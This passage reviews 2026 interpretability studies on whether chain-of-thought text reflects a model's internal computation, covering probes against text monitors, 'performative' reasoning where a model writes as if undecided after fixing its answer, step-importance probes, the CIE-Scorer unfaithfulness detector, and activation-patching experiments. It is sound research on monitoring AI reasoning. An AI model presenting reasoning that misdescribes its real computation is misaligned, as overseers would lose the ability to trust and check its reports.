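In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied many more answers but did not trace circuits. They tested DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B on two multiple-choice tests. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond has difficult graduate-level science questions. They cut off each chain of thought at successive points and used three methods to predict the model's final answer.

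The first was a probe that received the model's activations up to that point and learned which tokens to weight most. Simpler probes that used one token at a time performed near chance. The second was forced answering, in which the model had to choose an option immediately. The third was a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read only the text and reported which option, if any, the model had committed to.

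On MMLU, the probe and forced answering predicted most final answers from the start, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA, all three began near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when a model keeps writing as if it were undecided although its answer is already available internally. They measure this with

performativity = |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|,

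where the slope is the rate at which accuracy rises over the chain of thought. As an invented example, if the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 85% to 95% and the monitor's from 40% to 90%, the slopes are 0.1 and 0.5 and the performativity is 0.4. If both rise by 60 points, it is zero.

| Performativity | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, probe and monitor | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| DeepSeek-R1, forced answer and monitor | 0.505 | 0.010 |
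| GPT-OSS, probe and monitor | 0.435 | 0.227 |
| GPT-OSS, forced answer and monitor | 0.334 | 0.185 |

The contrast between MMLU and GPQA is very clear for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-OSS's performativity score on GPQA was still about half its score on MMLU, so the written reasoning can lag behind the internal answer even on a hard test. The measure also ignores any constant gap between the probe and the monitor, so a probe that stayed 30 points ahead throughout would give a performativity of zero.

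Boppana and colleagues also calculated what would happen if DeepSeek-R1 stopped writing once the probe was confident enough. On MMLU, stopping at 95% confidence and using the probe's answer would keep 97% of the original performance with 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA, stopping at 80% confidence would also keep 97% with half the tokens. Even on GPQA, the harder test, the model wrote much of its text after the probe could predict the answer.

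### An early answer can be a reasoned one

An early answer shows that the model did not need the later steps to reach it, but the model may still have reasoned while processing the question. For example, Claude can work out in a single forward pass that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. A probe at the start of its chain of thought could detect Austin whether the model had taken those two steps or used a shortcut. Boppana and colleagues attribute the early answers on MMLU to recall, which is plausible for many of the questions, but their probes did not test this explanation.

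An early answer can also be provisional. One MMLU question asked what Python 3 would print for a Python 2-style command. The probe's top prediction was option B at the start, and its confidence rose to 90% as DeepSeek-R1 considered the options. When the model considered the difference between the two versions at the 38th step, both its text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer. On a question about the term "New World Order", by contrast, the probe's confidence stayed above 90% while the model went through all four options three times.

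The researchers also checked whether moments such as backtracking and sudden realisations reflect real uncertainty. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. The monitor found 0.020 such moments per step in these responses and 0.045 in the rest, which suggests that many of these moments do reflect uncertainty. But they were almost half as frequent in the high-confidence responses as in the rest, so a written "wait" is weak evidence of a change inside the model. Shifts in the probe's confidence also did not consistently come just before or after these moments.

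In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. This leaves less text to check, which makes internal evidence more valuable.

### Which written steps the answer needs

Some written steps may matter even when most do not. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, looked for the steps that matter in five reasoning models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. They used mathematics problems that a model solved with a chain of thought but got wrong in at least four of five attempts without one. This excludes questions the model could answer immediately.

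The researchers removed steps one at a time, as long as the rest remained good enough by two measures. The first is

sufficiency = correct answers from the remaining steps / answers sampled,

with five answers sampled each time. The second, attainability, measures how likely the model would be to write the shortened text. Without it, a single sentence stating the answer would count as a perfect chain of thought. Both measures had to stay at 0.8 or above.

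The study compared three ways of choosing which steps to remove first. One used gradients to estimate each step's influence on later steps, another used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rank the steps based on the text, and the third chose steps at random.

| Order of removal | Share of steps left |
|---|---|
| Influence estimated from gradients | 18–31% |
| Ranking from the text | 31–43% |
| Random | 22–33% |

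The gradient method left the fewest steps in nine of ten combinations of model and dataset, but it beat random removal by at most about four percentage points. For OLMo 3 on one dataset, random removal did better. The main result is therefore that most steps can be removed, regardless of the order of removal. The model may still have used a removable step, because two steps can supply the same information and the model can answer with either.

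Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues then trained probes to distinguish needed steps from removable ones. The probes used only the activations at a step, which depend on the text so far and not on what the model writes next. They were at least 80% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Gemini, which classified the steps from the text, reached at most 60%. When the model processed a step without the preceding text, the probes' accuracy fell by 10 to 20 percentage points.

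The comparison with Gemini favours the probes because only the probes learned from labelled examples. A small text model trained on the same labels is a fairer comparison, and it also did worse than the probes. The labels excluded steps that the procedure removed only in its second stage, which may have made the task easier.

When a different model processed the same text, a probe on that model's activations predicted the labels about as well. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues take this as a sign that models represent importance in similar ways. It also means the probe may be detecting which steps the problem requires, rather than how the model that wrote them reached its answer.

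### Comparing a circuit with the text

A more direct test of faithfulness would compare each written step with the computation behind it. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, May 2026) introduced CIE-Scorer, a detector that attempts this with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

For each sentence, the method first selects a few tokens where the model was uncertain and where substituting another word would change the rest of the sentence or the model's later predictions. It then builds a small attribution graph around these tokens, and a neural network compresses the graph into a vector. A second vector represents the written sentence. It is the average of the model's internal states in layer 15 as it processes the sentence, adjusted to be comparable with the first vector.

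The method then links the sentences into two networks, one built from the circuit vectors and one from the text vectors. In each, a sentence connects to the next one and to later sentences with similar vectors. The mismatch between the networks is

distance = min over π of Σ [α(A₁(i,j) − A₂(k,l))² + (1 − α)‖X₁(i) − X₂(k)‖²] π(i,k) π(j,l),

where X holds the sentence vectors, A holds the strengths of the links, and π matches sentences in one network to sentences in the other. The first term compares how the sentences connect and the second compares their content, with α setting the balance. Training reduces the distance for chains of thought that people labelled faithful and increases it for those they labelled unfaithful. The detector flags any chain whose distance exceeds a threshold.

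| Accuracy | Logic | Common misconceptions | Algebra | Biomedicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIE-Scorer | 69% | 78% | 77% | 78% |
| Language model judging the text | 53% | 61% | 74% | 70% |
| Best other method tested | 58% | 68% | 74% | 70% |

Circuit-based reasoning verification, retrained for this task, was the best alternative to CIE-Scorer on common misconceptions, but it ran out of memory on logic and biomedicine. CIE-Scorer traced 62–69% fewer tokens, which made longer chains of thought feasible.

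The accuracy is promising, but it measures only agreement with annotators' judgements of the text. Annotators looked for signs such as reasons that seemed to justify an answer already chosen, or steps that didn't connect to the answer. They had no record of what the model computed, so their labels could be wrong when the text is misleading.

Both vectors also come from the model's internal states, and training shapes the distance between them to match the labels, so a large distance need not mean that the text misdescribes what the circuit did. Training the same kind of detector on the layer-15 states alone would show how much the circuits add.

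Shen and colleagues report that some detectors worked on subjects they were not trained on. The detector trained on biomedicine had as high an F1 score on logic as the detector trained on logic. Transfer to and from algebra was much weaker, with most scores below half of normal.

### Moving activations from a chain of thought into a direct answer

If chain-of-thought prompting changes the computation that produces an answer, copying activations from a run with such a prompt into a run without one should help the model answer directly. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?* (2026), Chen, Plaat and van Stein tested this with two Pythia models on GSM8K. One prompt included three worked examples before the problem, and the other gave only the problem. They used sparse autoencoders to decompose the state at the last token in layer 2 into features, then replaced feature values from the plain prompt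 with those from the prompt with examples.

In the model with 2.8 billion parameters, transferring 20 features usually made the correct answer more likely. With the larger of two feature dictionaries, transferring two features raised the correct answer's log-probability by more than 3.2, which is about a 25-fold increase in probability if the logarithm is natural. In the model with 70 million parameters, the effects varied widely, and transferring features often made the correct answer less likely. The researchers conclude that chain-of-thought prompting makes reasoning more faithful, but only in sufficiently large models.

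The evidence supports only the conclusion that the patch has a clear effect in the larger model and no reliable benefit in the smaller one. The smaller model may have had no useful solution to transfer. In the larger model, randomly chosen features often worked better than the features that differed most between the prompts. Chen and colleagues infer that useful information is widely distributed. Another possible explanation is that almost any shift towards the state produced by worked examples helps, perhaps by making the model more likely to output a number. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that a patch at the final token doesn't trace effects through the reasoning process.

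In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (August 2026), Dura, Öztürk and Tekir studied Qwen2.5-0.5B on 32 short word problems. They recorded every attention head's output at every token of a written chain of thought, then inserted these outputs, one at a time, into a run without a chain of thought, just after the words "The answer is".

Single heads had little effect. The researchers therefore grouped the source tokens by part of speech, chose the three most effective heads for each group, and inserted the selected outputs together. They measured how far the resulting predictions P were from the chain-of-thought predictions Q with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

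JSD = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = (P + Q)/2.

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two distributions differ, from zero for identical predictions to a maximum of 0.693. Patching reduced the average JSD by 38%, from 0.3865 to 0.2415. When the researchers instead chose heads by the correct answer's lead over the closest competing answer, patching recovered 18% of the difference between the two runs.

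Dura and colleagues repeated the experiment with activations from a different problem, which had its own numbers and names. The divergence still fell to 0.2594, a drop 88% as large as the original one, so most of the effect can't come from intermediate results specific to the problem. They suggest that the heads carry reusable support for reasoning, but a general signal about the form of the answer would also fit the result. In both versions, they chose the heads that best brought the output closer to the same target, so selection may account for some of the improvement. Random activations did not produce comparable gains.

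Switching off the selected heads while the model wrote its steps reduced the number of problems solved from 21 to 0. Switching off the same number of random heads reduced it to 12. But switching off the selected heads also cut correct answers from 10 to 4 when the model answered without a chain of thought. With the heads off, the model sometimes left out the phrase that introduces the answer or mixed in details from the example problem. The heads are important to the model's answers, but they don't form a circuit that carries out only reasoning.

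### Interventions that change the mechanism

These patching and ablation experiments assume that the rest of the model works as it did before the intervention. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) challenges that assumption. The study examined three-digit addition in GPT-OSS-20B, using 256 written solutions in a standard form. For example, to solve 111 + 435, the model adds 400 to get 511, then 30 to get 541, then 5 to get 546.

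If the model uses the 511, changing it to 611 in the text should make the next sum 641. Across five such steps, the model gave the output that matched the altered number only 39.3% of the time on average. Even when it only had to copy the final sum, it copied the altered one about half the time. These results seem to suggest that the model often doesn't use its written steps.

As another explanation, the researchers propose that the model normally uses the number but relies on it less once it is wrong. They let the model continue writing after a change and labelled 60 of the resulting solutions by hand. The model explicitly corrected the error in 73% of them and carried it through to the end in 3%. In the rest, it reached the right answer by adding an unnecessary step or ignoring its own working.

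To test this explanation, the researchers recorded attention patterns from unaltered solutions to 20 other problems. For the step that adds the tens, they then imposed these patterns on the altered solutions, forcing the model to attend to the text as it normally would.

| Attention during the altered step | Next sum follows the altered number |
|---|---|
| Free to change | 21.1% |
| Fixed to patterns from unaltered solutions | 73.3% |
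| Fixed to patterns from other altered solutions | 14.7% |

The last row shows that fixing attention alone does not produce the increase. Changing the number inside the model also had the most effect in layers 5 to 19. Kang and colleagues infer that early layers detect the inconsistency and that attention then shifts away from the altered number. A change in the middle layers comes too late to trigger this shift but early enough to affect the answer.

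This is good evidence that the intervention changes how the model reaches its answer. It doesn't show how often the model uses the step without intervention, because the 73.3% also comes from an artificial condition. The pattern was weaker for most of the other steps, and the model can easily recover in addition problems because the original numbers are still in the question.

The objection goes further than the earlier problem of backup components, because one wrong digit was enough to change which path the model used. A test that changes a written step and checks the answer can therefore make a faithful chain of thought look unfaithful. An intervention can also cause the opposite error by activating a path that the model doesn't normally use, as happened in work cited by Kang and colleagues, so a successful swap of Texas for California could overstate the role of Texas in the original answer.

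An experimenter could avoid the inconsistency by also changing the question from 111 + 435 to 211 + 435. The 611 would then be correct, and the model would have no error to detect. But the model would write 641 whether it used the 611 or ignored it and worked from the question, so the experimenter could no longer determine which it had done.
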